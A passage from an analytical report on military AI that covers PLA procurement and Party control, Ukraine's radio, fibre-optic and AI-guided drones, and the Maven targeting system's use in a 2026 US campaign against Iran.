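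Procurement notices cover far more of the PLA's activity. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, inviting bids from Chinese companies. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the notices, then read many themselves, focusing on command, intelligence and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to spot camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines by their sound or predict political events from news and social media.

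Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage afterwards. Almost none concerned choosing a weapon or deciding when to fire. This pattern fits decision support better than hyperwar, but the evidence is only moderate because Probasco and colleagues had no access to classified notices and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies.

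The requests look like experiments, since most had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. CSET also studied 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. The PLA was evidently trying out many suppliers, though state-owned companies and defence research institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places. An earlier CSET sample covered 119 contracts from April to November 2020. About 38 per cent of them were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles and about 17 per cent for surveillance and intelligence, according to AFPC's *China's AI Ambitions and U.S. Competition* (2025). The two samples cannot be used to measure growth, because the earlier one covered a shorter period and only three of the PLA's services.

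Several Chinese projects resemble American ones. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same three researchers, compares PLA requests for large numbers of cheap drones to Replicator, and other PLA requests to the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. The researchers also found many requests for ways to detect US submarines and track US satellites. These are stronger evidence that China is reacting to the United States because they respond to particular American strengths, whereas both countries could have learned the value of cheap drones from Ukraine.

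### How the PLA learns without fighting

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so hardly any of its serving officers have commanded troops in one. The PLA has to learn about modern combat from other countries' wars, from exercises and simulations, and from Russia.

China is following the war in Ukraine closely. One request in Probasco and colleagues' collection sought software to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images quickly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* reports that Chinese experts have drawn on the war in planning for drones, and that the PLA has relied on drones throughout simulated attacks on Taiwan, ending with precision airdrops to support a landing. But much of Chinese analysts' interest has little to do with fast decisions. *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow* (Cheung 2026) describes them studying how Russia has kept fighting under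 sanctions, surveillance and the constant threat of drones. The Department of Defense reports that PLA authors now expect a war with the United States to require mobilizing the whole country.

It is harder to show that these lessons have changed the PLA. Defense One (2024) credits the war with shaping a reorganisation in April 2024, when China split its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks. The timing is consistent with that claim, but domestic factors could also explain the change. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's heavy investment in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing what it learns from Ukraine and the Middle East.

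Even correct lessons can take a long time to reach PLA troops. The PLA issues its doctrine in generations, and 21 years passed between the 1999 generation and the 2020 joint operations outline. According to the Department of Defense, PLA leaders have complained that this system prevents regular updates based on experience.

China can learn from the war in Ukraine through Russia, which has reportedly passed on tactical insights, according to Defense One. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Authoritarian Learning* describes a division of labour in which Russia improvises at the front and China contributes industrial capacity. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general quoted by CEPA, describes a "learning community" that also includes Iran and North Korea, and says that China is already testing advanced fibre-optic drones. A pilot steers these drones through a long, thin cable, which radio jamming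 cannot affect. Autonomy also gets around jamming, by removing the need for a pilot. In this case, the lesson China has taken from the war would keep a person in control of the weapon.

The PLA also tries to produce experience at home. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army assessment, calls it a "learning adversary" that is improving through realistic training against dedicated opposing units. These "blue forces" copy the US military's equipment, organisation and tactics, and Chinese officers call them whetstones for their own troops. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, adds that simulations both train soldiers who have never fought and generate data for an eventual "command brain", an AI system that would help to run a battle.

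Simulated data contain any mistakes the designers made. Suppose a planner needs 30 drones to reach a target, and the simulation assumes that jamming will stop one in ten. The planner sends 34. If jamming in a real war stops six in ten, about 14 arrive and the attack fails. A military at war would discover the error after its first attack, but running the simulation again would not reveal it. An AI trained on those runs would learn the wrong jamming rate.

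China's leaders made their plan for intelligentized warfare before they could learn from the war in Ukraine. Xi's order, the white paper and the goal for 2027 all predate Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The PLA has since found new tactics to copy and new problems to study in foreign wars, but it has done so within that plan.

### Party control and unreliable data

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and its commanders share authority with political commissars who protect the Party's interests. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan and several other places who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They warn that sharing authority in this way could cause confusion in wartime and slow the PLA's responses. They also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for, such as the tanker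 aircraft in the earlier example. Software might find the tanker in seconds, but the advantage would be lost if an officer then waited ten minutes for permission to fire.

AI also appeals to China's leaders as a means of centralized control. Kania describes a habit called "skip-echelon command", in which senior officers use modern communications to bypass their subordinates and direct small units. AI could let them do this on a much larger scale. Probasco and her co-authors write in Foreign Affairs that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use decision-support systems in place of inexperienced officers. Xi has purged many commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, and Nouwens suggests that continuing corruption could lead him to turn to AI to bypass disloyal commanders.

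AI that behaves unexpectedly can also embarrass the Party. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they appeared to go out of control, with comments calling the Party "corrupt and incompetent". A weapon that disobeyed orders would be a far more serious problem. The Party therefore has more to gain from AI that gives Beijing a better view of the battlefield than from AI that makes its own decisions at the front. Favoring the first kind would set China's approach apart from hyperwar, which relies on machines making decisions.

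Analysts disagree about how seriously the PLA is preparing to fight. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath 2025) argues that it remains focused on keeping the Party in power, whereas *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk 2026) argues that its purpose is to win wars. The purges fit both accounts, since Xi could be removing officers because he doubts their loyalty or because corrupt ones have left the PLA unfit for war. The Pentagon's judgment that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 favours Tirk's view. If Heath is right, some of the spending on military AI may be more useful to the Party for monitoring its officers than for fighting.

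Nouwens reports that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled command a distant prospect because of bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of skilled people and trustworthy data. Targeting models need data that is not available on the internet, such as classified images of foreign equipment and the signals that particular radars emit. Militaries collect such data in combat, of which the PLA has seen very little. Its peacetime records may also be unreliable. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the effects of corruption. An AI that relied on those maintenance records would overestimate how many missiles were ready to fire.

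### How much restraint China accepts

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in December 2025 that "the adversary has no rules on this. None." According to GovCIO's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, he was talking about hacking and the use of AI agents to break into computer systems, so his remark is weak evidence about whether China would let weapons choose their own targets.

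In articles for the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, in 2023 and 2025, Wang Ronghui set out a theory of "dissipative warfare", which aims to create growing disorder in an enemy's military, politics and economy. Ruzic reads the theory as a plan to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review, and concludes that Chinese planners are "designing around" Western rules. But he acknowledges that he is inferring China's approach from outside signs. Wang's articles may also contain ideas that the Central Military Commission has never approved.

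A 2021 Chinese government paper on military AI called for weapons to stay under human control, and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. However, China has also proposed a very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons that states should ban. Official statements supporting human control are easy to make, and foreigners cannot check whether the PLA follows them. The Party's fear of losing control over its own army is a better reason to expect restraint. That fear applies most strongly to decisions that could start or widen a war, and it does much less to protect civilians near a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

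Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that secrecy still surrounded China's military uses of AI, and two years later Probasco and colleagues could not establish which of the requested systems the PLA had adopted or how well they worked. Nobody outside China can say with confidence whether anyone built the system for controlling 80 aircraft. Even if it exists, procurement notices would not show how long its operator has to reject a target or how often operators do so.

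## Ukraine and the argument that combat drives adoption

Ukraine and Russia have plenty of the combat evidence that China's planners lack. Since February 2022 their soldiers have tried out new weapons on each other, filmed the results and learned within months how the enemy would respond. Their war is the best place to test the view that combat, rather than policy, drives the adoption of military AI. The history of the small attack drone supports only part of that view. Soldiers and small companies did much of the inventing, but ministries strongly influenced how many units received the drones.

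### Radio, cable and onboard AI

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the camera feed and steers by radio until the drone hits its target. Ukrainian makers have roughly doubled their output of military drones each year and should make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

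The radio link is the FPV's weak point. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, came away "a bit disillusioned" after serving with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024. In his essay for War on the Rocks, Jajcay wrote that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target, and he blamed the misses on faulty equipment as well as jamming.

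Russia surprised Ukraine in 2024 by becoming the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The drone unwinds the cable behind it as it flies, which defeats jamming, but the spool adds more than a kilogram, and makers have to rebalance the whole drone around it. They also have to wind the bare fibre perfectly, because a single kink can ruin it. Russian makers buy pre-wound spools from Chinese companies, while Ukrainian makers had to teach themselves to wind their own, mostly on home-made machines. A momentary power cut can spoil a batch.

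In January 2026 Denys Shmyhal, who had just left the post of defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic FPVs since July 2025, or roughly 59,000 a month. The maker of one Russian model, the Knyaz Vandal, claims that Russia builds up to 50,000 a month of that model alone. Fibre-optic models still made up no more than 15 per cent of Ukraine's drones at the front, while the researcher Rob Lee put their share at 30 to 50 per cent of FPVs in some Russian units. Because Lee's figure covers only some units, the overall gap between the two armies is probably smaller.

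The price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has since risen from about $300 to about $2,500, The Kyiv Independent reports, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. If both kinds of drone cost $350 without the spool, the price of a long-range fibre-optic drone has gone from $650 to $2,850, or from about twice the price of a radio drone to about eight times. It would now have to be eight times as likely to hit to produce as many hits for the same money, which is impossible wherever radio drones succeed more than about one time in eight. Jajcay's team did far better than that, so the expensive cable makes sense only where jamming stops nearly all radio drones or where they could not reach the target.

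Onboard AI deals with jamming by removing the need for a link to the pilot in the last stretch of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drones dozens of units already use. The pilot flew the drone towards a moving car and selected the car on a screen. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick. A small computer on the drone kept it on course to the car, as it is designed to do over the last 500 metres. Axe dates the large-scale use of such guidance on FPVs to 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and since the spring they have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres from the front.

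Combat hit rates for these drones are hard to establish. According to Ruzic, by mid-2024 Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet, a larger attack drone costing at least $30,000, but Russia has reason to publicize hits and say little about misses. Some Lancets use computers made by the American company Nvidia to recognize targets. Ukraine's figures come from a test in September 2026. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. To pass, a maker needed two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven makers did so.

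If every drone had a 50 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt, each maker would also have had a 50 per cent chance of passing, and there would have been about a 6 per cent chance that six or more passed. The drones were therefore probably more accurate than that, at least on a test range where the ministry reported no jammers or decoys. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting figure.

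Jamming no longer works against these drones, so defenders have to block them or shoot them down. Ukrainian soldiers hang nets over roads. Russia has reportedly tested a laser called Posokh against drones that jamming cannot stop, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, July 25, 2025* (2025). Ukrainian troops have used an AI-equipped gun turret that can destroy fibre-optic drones, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026).

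A drone that never transmits is also harder to notice, since many detectors pick up radio signals. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned in July that Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drones might escape conventional detectors for this reason. Ukrainian crews had already brought down such Molniyas with interceptor drones for the first time in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Ukraine says that Russia began testing them over the city of Zaporizhzhia in May, so the crews took no more than two months to start shooting them down.

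### Who chooses the target

An AI-guided FPV drone steers itself to a target that a pilot has already chosen, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. Neither is a Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the work of destroying an incoming attack drone. Chomsky explains in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that an operator still picks the target and gives the command to engage.

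The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia appear to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 one struck a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe no person chose the exact target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code for recognizing targets. An operator seems to have programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it picked out an object it had been trained to recognize, such as a propane tank.

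This is good evidence, though all of it came through Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not include a picture of the remains of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine is testing weapons of the same type. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister from January to July 2026, said that a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot had carried out test strikes in occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

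Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an older, much weaker claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

| Drone | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV | Pilot | Pilot | Mass use |
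| Fibre-optic FPV | Pilot | Pilot, through the cable | Mass use, by Russia since 2024 |
| AI-guided FPV | Pilot | Software, from about 500 metres | Large scale since 2025 |
| AI-guided interceptor | Operator | Software | Growing after combat tests |
| Russian Molniya with onboard AI | Software, in a place the operator sets | Software | Tests since May 2026 |
| Ukrainian drone used in Crimea | Software | Software | Tests only |

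Drones lower in the table strike longer after the last human decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, an AI-guided FPV covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if an ambulance stops beside the target. A drone that flies 30 kilometres on its own at the same speed arrives 18 minutes after the last human decision, and that decision selected a place rather than a particular object.

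The choice between cable and AI affects both the hit rate and the pilot's control over the attack. Cable lets the pilot decide until the moment of impact, while AI guidance completes the final approach without relying on the pilot. If cable stays expensive, both armies will have one more reason to let software finish the attack.

### How a lesson reaches the factory

Ukraine has several channels for passing information from drone pilots to manufacturers. Developers work close to front-line units and send them new software during the fighting. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, connects companies with soldiers and arranges trials. According to Ruzic, it gets commercial technology into combat within weeks. After one trial of long-range attack drones, manufacturers received detailed feedback through a secure chat in DELTA, the military's digital system for sharing battlefield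 information, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1 leads testing of Ukrainian fixed-wing loitering munitions beyond 40 kilometres*.

Combat units also influence how money is spent. The e-points scheme gives a unit points for each Russian target it can prove it destroyed, which it can exchange for drones, jammers or ground robots. Units can also order directly from makers through Brave1 Market, a subsidized online marketplace. The government planned to make about 70 per cent of its drone purchases in 2026 through another ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence. A company whose drones keep missing should therefore lose customers within months, even if no ministry has cancelled its contract.

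The market works less well in practice. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit's vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Units have to wait for reliable models, and the quality they get often depends on how much money they can raise. Points could widen these differences, because a unit that already has good drones destroys more and so earns more. Points also favor results that are easy to confirm on film, such as a burnt-out truck, over results that are not, such as a road the enemy has stopped using.

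The films are also used to train AI. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* reports that Ukraine has more than 5 million annotated videos from surveillance and attack drones. An annotation might mark where a tank is in the picture, so that a program can learn to recognise other tanks. In spring 2026 the defence ministry let companies from allied countries train models on this collection through a programme called Avenger Labs, on condition that Ukraine received the resulting models. About 20 companies expressed interest. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier Ukrainian system, Avengers, was already flagging roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week in September 2024.

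Such data go out of date. If Russian crews weld metal cages over their tanks, a program that learned from last year's tanks may miss them until new footage arrives. An army at war collects that footage every day, an advantage that buying a finished model cannot replace. The collection also shows people running and hiding as drones close in. Fedorov's aides said that the technology was mostly for identifying equipment, but someone could also use the footage to train a model to hunt soldiers.

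### The case for innovation from below

In *The Future of Military Innovation Studies* (2006), Adam Grissom reviewed research on how armed forces change. Scholars disagreed about whether civilian leaders, rival services, senior officers or military culture mattered most, but nearly all assumed that change comes from the top. Grissom argued that they had neglected changes that begin with soldiers in the field. For example, German crews in the Second World War turned an anti-aircraft gun into one of the war's most effective anti-tank weapons.

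Ukraine offers many examples. The K-2 brigade was using exploding FPVs early in the war. Volunteer engineers and charities supplied front-line units within days, much faster than normal procurement could have. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, used to make cameras that let people watch their pets from work and throw them treats. After the invasion, he switched to building attack drones on his own initiative because he wanted to protect his country.

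Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that militaries create norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate, through how they develop, test and use weapons. These norms can form before diplomats agree on rules. On this view, a pilot who lets go of the stick 500 metres from a truck is helping to establish how much human control is enough, even if nobody intends it.

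Events in Ukraine fit this argument well. The defence ministry says that it follows ethical principles and that a human still decides whether to strike. It also recommended buying six guidance systems because they could hit a target without anyone at the controls. "Human decision" has come to mean choosing the target at the start of the final approach, and this happened without any treaty negotiation. Small Wars Journal warns that American commanders could likewise make a habit of practices that policymakers are still trying to regulate.

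Practice in Ukraine has made it normal for software to steer weapons, but the older norm against letting it choose targets still has some force. If everyone already accepted weapons that choose their own targets, officials would have no reason to stress the human decision or to stay silent about Chasiv Yar. Fedorov openly favours such weapons and told Kramer that they are "the new nuclear weapons". Volodymyr Zelensky, the president who appointed him, has warned the United Nations that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year.

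### Civilian direction and organisational capacity

Barry Posen made the best-known case for change from above in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that military organisations seldom transform themselves because they value predictability and independence. Civilians force change when they see a growing danger, often with help from officers who disagree with their superiors. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force, which preferred bombers, to give priority to the fighters that Britain needed in 1940.

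Fedorov fits the pattern described in Posen's book. He had never served in the military, and had worked in digital advertising and on putting government services online. His Army of Drones project began in 2022, so the government was involved from the first year of the full-scale war. As defence minister he devised a strategy called Air, Land, Economy. It aimed to intercept at least 95 per cent of incoming drones and missiles, inflict casualties faster than Russia could recruit, and damage Russia's oil exports. By his own account, he raised the share of the weapons budget that went to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 per cent. He also had allies among officers. The commander of K-2 said that with Fedorov "we don't have to explain anything".

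The generals resisted, as Posen would expect. General Oleksandr Syrsky, the commander-in-chief, still used infantry and armoured vehicles in attacks. After an assault near Pokrovsk in spring 2026 led to heavy losses, Fedorov's adviser Serhii Sternenko called such treatment of soldiers "a crime", and the unit replied that he should enlist if he knew better. The unit had a point, since drones cannot yet do everything infantry can, and it said it was trying to save comrades who needed backup. In July Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, who had feuded with Syrsky, and then, after protests, dismissed Syrsky too.

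Fedorov's dismissal helps test the theory. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) reports that Sternenko and another technology adviser left at once and that the air force's deputy commander announced his resignation. Adoption should have slowed if it had depended on Fedorov, but within two months the ministry held its large test of AI guidance and recommended more systems for purchase. Although two months is a short time and Fedorov may have started the preparations, by July the programme apparently had enough support from units, companies and officials to continue without him. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September he announced a private successor to his old project, an "Army of Robots" meant to replace people on the battlefield.

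Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that an innovation spreads to states that can both pay for it and reorganise themselves to use it. An aircraft carrier requires a lot of money and reorganisation. An FPV drone costs less than many telephones, so the difference between armies should lie in how well they can train pilots, repair drones, secure parts and agree on standards. Kempkey and colleagues cite Horowitz's later argument that AI could favour first movers and states able to integrate it on a large scale.

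Horowitz's theory explains the fibre-optic gap better than the other two. Ukraine had inventive soldiers, a supportive government and more than 30 companies making fibre-optic drones by July 2025. But one company's ground stations often did not work with another's drones, and some companies sold drones and spools separately, so soldiers had to glue and solder them together. Russia bought standard spools and adapted its drones to fit them. Ukraine's main obstacle was the lack of a dependable way to turn a known idea into a hundred thousand identical drones, not a lack of money.

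Grissom noted that scholars generally reserve the word "innovation" for significant changes that affect how whole formations fight. By that standard, a unit that builds a new drone has invented something but has not yet changed the army. Kyiv's ministries paid for the designs that units favoured, tested them against common criteria and bought them in bulk. Sometimes the ministries acted before units did. While advising the minister, Sternenko promoted a new type of FPV that eight makers tested under jamming at ranges of up to 25 kilometres, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*.

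Combat therefore came before policy for the early FPVs and for the use of cable, which the Ukrainian government began to support after Russian drones had shown its value. But policy came first for e-points and Avenger Labs, which officials designed to use what combat produced. Because Russia and Ukraine fight each other every day, each new defence immediately creates demand for a way around it. The United States and China do not face this pressure and can spend years buying a drone that the other side already knows how to stop.

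Ukraine's plans do not amount to hyperwar either. Air, Land, Economy set targets for interceptions, casualties and oil exports, but none for the share of decisions that machines should make. Fedorov expects robots to do all of the fighting in the distant future, with no people left near the front, but this idea did not become an order to the army. The ministry continued to insist on a human decision after he left.

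### Whether the lessons hold in the Taiwan Strait

The drones that dominate the front in Ukraine could not cross the Taiwan Strait. It is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and most units fly their fibre-optic FPVs 15 to 25 kilometres. These drones would matter on beaches and in ports if Chinese troops landed, or if small boats carried the drones within range. The fixed-wing drones that attack Russian convoys 240 kilometres behind the front could make the crossing, but an FPV-sized charge that destroys a truck would do little damage to a warship. Ukraine's explosive boats are more relevant to a war over the strait. They helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea, although Ukraine had almost no navy.

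Software would not transfer automatically either. A model trained on videos of tanks in Ukrainian fields has learned little about recognizing a landing ship at night in rough water. China and Taiwan would both start with far less relevant footage than Ukraine has of Russian vehicles.

The time available to learn from combat may matter most. Russia surprised Ukraine with fibre-optic drones in 2024, and in January 2026 Syrsky said his forces were still catching up. A landing on Taiwan could succeed or fail within weeks, before factories had corrected one serious mistake. A year-long blockade would leave more time to learn, but Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, has no land borders with friendly countries, so its defenders would have to receive new parts by sea or air through the blockade.

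Ukraine can also buy drone parts from China. Ukraine and Russia both import most of their fibre-optic cable from there, often from the same suppliers. In a war over Taiwan, China could keep that cable for itself and stop selling other drone parts to its enemies. If the United States copied Ukraine's drones, it would therefore need another source of parts.

Ukraine's methods of learning carry over to other militaries better than its particular weapons do. Ruzic thinks other militaries can copy its practice of having engineers work beside units, its channels for commercial technology and its use of contracts that depend on performance in combat. He doubts they can reproduce the threat to national survival that makes Ukrainians accept risks and rush paperwork. The planned US command for autonomous weapons, modelled partly on Ukraine, will have to make such methods work in peacetime, when nobody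 can confirm how a drone performs against a real enemy.

### How lessons spread among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

Russia and Ukraine learn from each other's weapons by studying captured drones and wreckage. Russian specialists took apart captured Bumblebees, AI-guided drones that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had funded for Ukraine, and praised the quality of their parts. Ukrainian experts read the data on the unencrypted computer from the Russian Molniya drone.

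Kempkey and colleagues examine how these lessons reach other states. They ask whether smaller wars create risks that researchers who concentrate on great powers overlook. Ukraine is their clearest example of a testing ground for AI weapons. They add that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which form a learning community, also develop weapons together and help one another evade sanctions.

China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and in July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian reconnaissance and decoy drone made entirely of Chinese parts. Iran designed the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses, and it applies what it learns from their performance in Ukraine to weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Shahed-type drones at Alabuga,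 an industrial zone in Russia. If those workers return home, they will bring practical knowledge of mass production that North Korea could not get by studying a captured drone.

Ukraine's partners also learn from the war. In July 2025 Kyiv invited Western manufacturers to test their weapons at the front. Britain increased its drone deliveries to Ukraine from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, and German companies send software updates to the front based on combat reports. Lessons therefore spread through both groups of states, and fastest along existing trade routes and alliances.

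Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this makes a war between great powers more likely. The first judgment is well supported for parts and designs, but less so for tactics and doctrine, because customs records and wreckage can show where a chip came from but not whether a Chinese officer has changed his plans. Trade is also an imperfect sign of military cooperation, since the Chinese companies that sell cable to Russia also sell it to Ukraine. They can learn which spools fail in combat from both armies' complaints.

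## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the American war against Iran, AI helped officers at headquarters decide what to hit, whereas in Ukraine it mostly steers small drones to targets that pilots have picked. Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026, and by 9 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. The main program they used, the Maven Smart System, is decision-support software, and officials say people made the final decisions. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. By mid-September the Pentagon had not published an explanation of the strike.

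### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than people to watch it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts had been spending 16-hour days looking for small anomalies on their screens. His statement is the official account. Maven's engineers trained models to search the footage and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared.

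Google, an early partner, left Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Detection had improved, but analysts still had to move information by hand between separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Palantir responded by putting everything on one map. The version that US Central Command (CENTCOM) used for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

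In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Officers can use language models to question Maven in ordinary English and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of use, but news organisations reported that the military used Claude in the Iran campaign.

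Maven therefore began as a response to a problem soldiers had faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. Pentagon officials created the programme and funded it for about nine years before Epic Fury.

### Six steps, from detection to assessment

CSIS pieced together how the system works from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's documents and published interviews. The table follows a target through it.

| Step | What software does | What people do |
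|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searches satellite images and drone video and draws a yellow box around possible targets | Set tasks and review what the software flags |
| Identification | Labels the object and shows other intelligence about it on the same map | Confirm or correct the label |
| Ranking | Helps put targets in order of priority, and ranks the available aircraft and missiles | Compare time to strike, distance and fuel, then choose |
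| Approval | Lets the user send an order without changing programs | Order the strike |
| Strike | Guides some weapons in flight | Launch the weapon |
| Assessment | Brings images of the result to the user's screen | Judge the damage |

This is how the system is meant to work, but no one has published a record of how closely each headquarters followed it in Iran. Officials' statements fit the table. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that AI helped build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack. DefenseScoop reported that in March CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he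 did not name the systems his command was using.

Cooper's assurance covers the approval step. By then, software has searched the images, suggested what each object is and helped decide which to review first. An officer working down the ranked list can reject a target on it but will not notice one the software left off, and may have no independent way to check how the software labelled an object.

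### What the figures measure

CENTCOM counted 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. That is an average of about 320 a day over 41 days, which agrees well with CSIS's separate estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled down (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026).

The first day was by far the busiest. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 on 5 March, so the pace had dropped to a little over 200 a day if that count was up to date. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the first targets as command centres, air defences, launch sites and airfields. Airfields are fixed, and planners had probably listed many of these targets long before the war. Software that finds a new target in seconds would have helped more with mobile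 launchers in later weeks than with the opening wave. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* likewise gives much of the credit to decades of investment and skilled people.

Estimates of how much AI added differ widely. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which the United States carried out without Maven. The two estimates conflict if they compare the same thing, and CSIS does not give its baseline. Cooper's figure is safer because he had good reason to make the campaign sound impressive and still claimed only that it was nearly double.

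In his statement to Congress, Stanley said that AI had compressed targeting "from days into seconds", but also that synchronizing targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. He was presumably describing different parts of the work, since searching a database can take seconds while getting several headquarters to agree on a plan takes hours. Neither figure is the time from detection to explosion, which also includes the weapon's flight. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies about as fast as an airliner and needs roughly an hour to reach a target 850 kilometres away.

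The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to Pfaff's monograph, the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work in those exercises. CSIS reports that the equivalent cell in the 2003 Iraq War had more than 2,000. Nobody has published the number of people who worked on targets in Iran.

If 20 people working 12-hour days had to process 1,000 targets in a day, they would have roughly 14 minutes of combined attention for each. A staff of 2,000 would have had 24 hours per target, but if Cukor's estimate applied to them, they would have spent only 43 minutes of that on analysis. So even if software gathered all the data perfectly, the 20 people would have a third as much time to analyze each target. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the analysis the software can do well.

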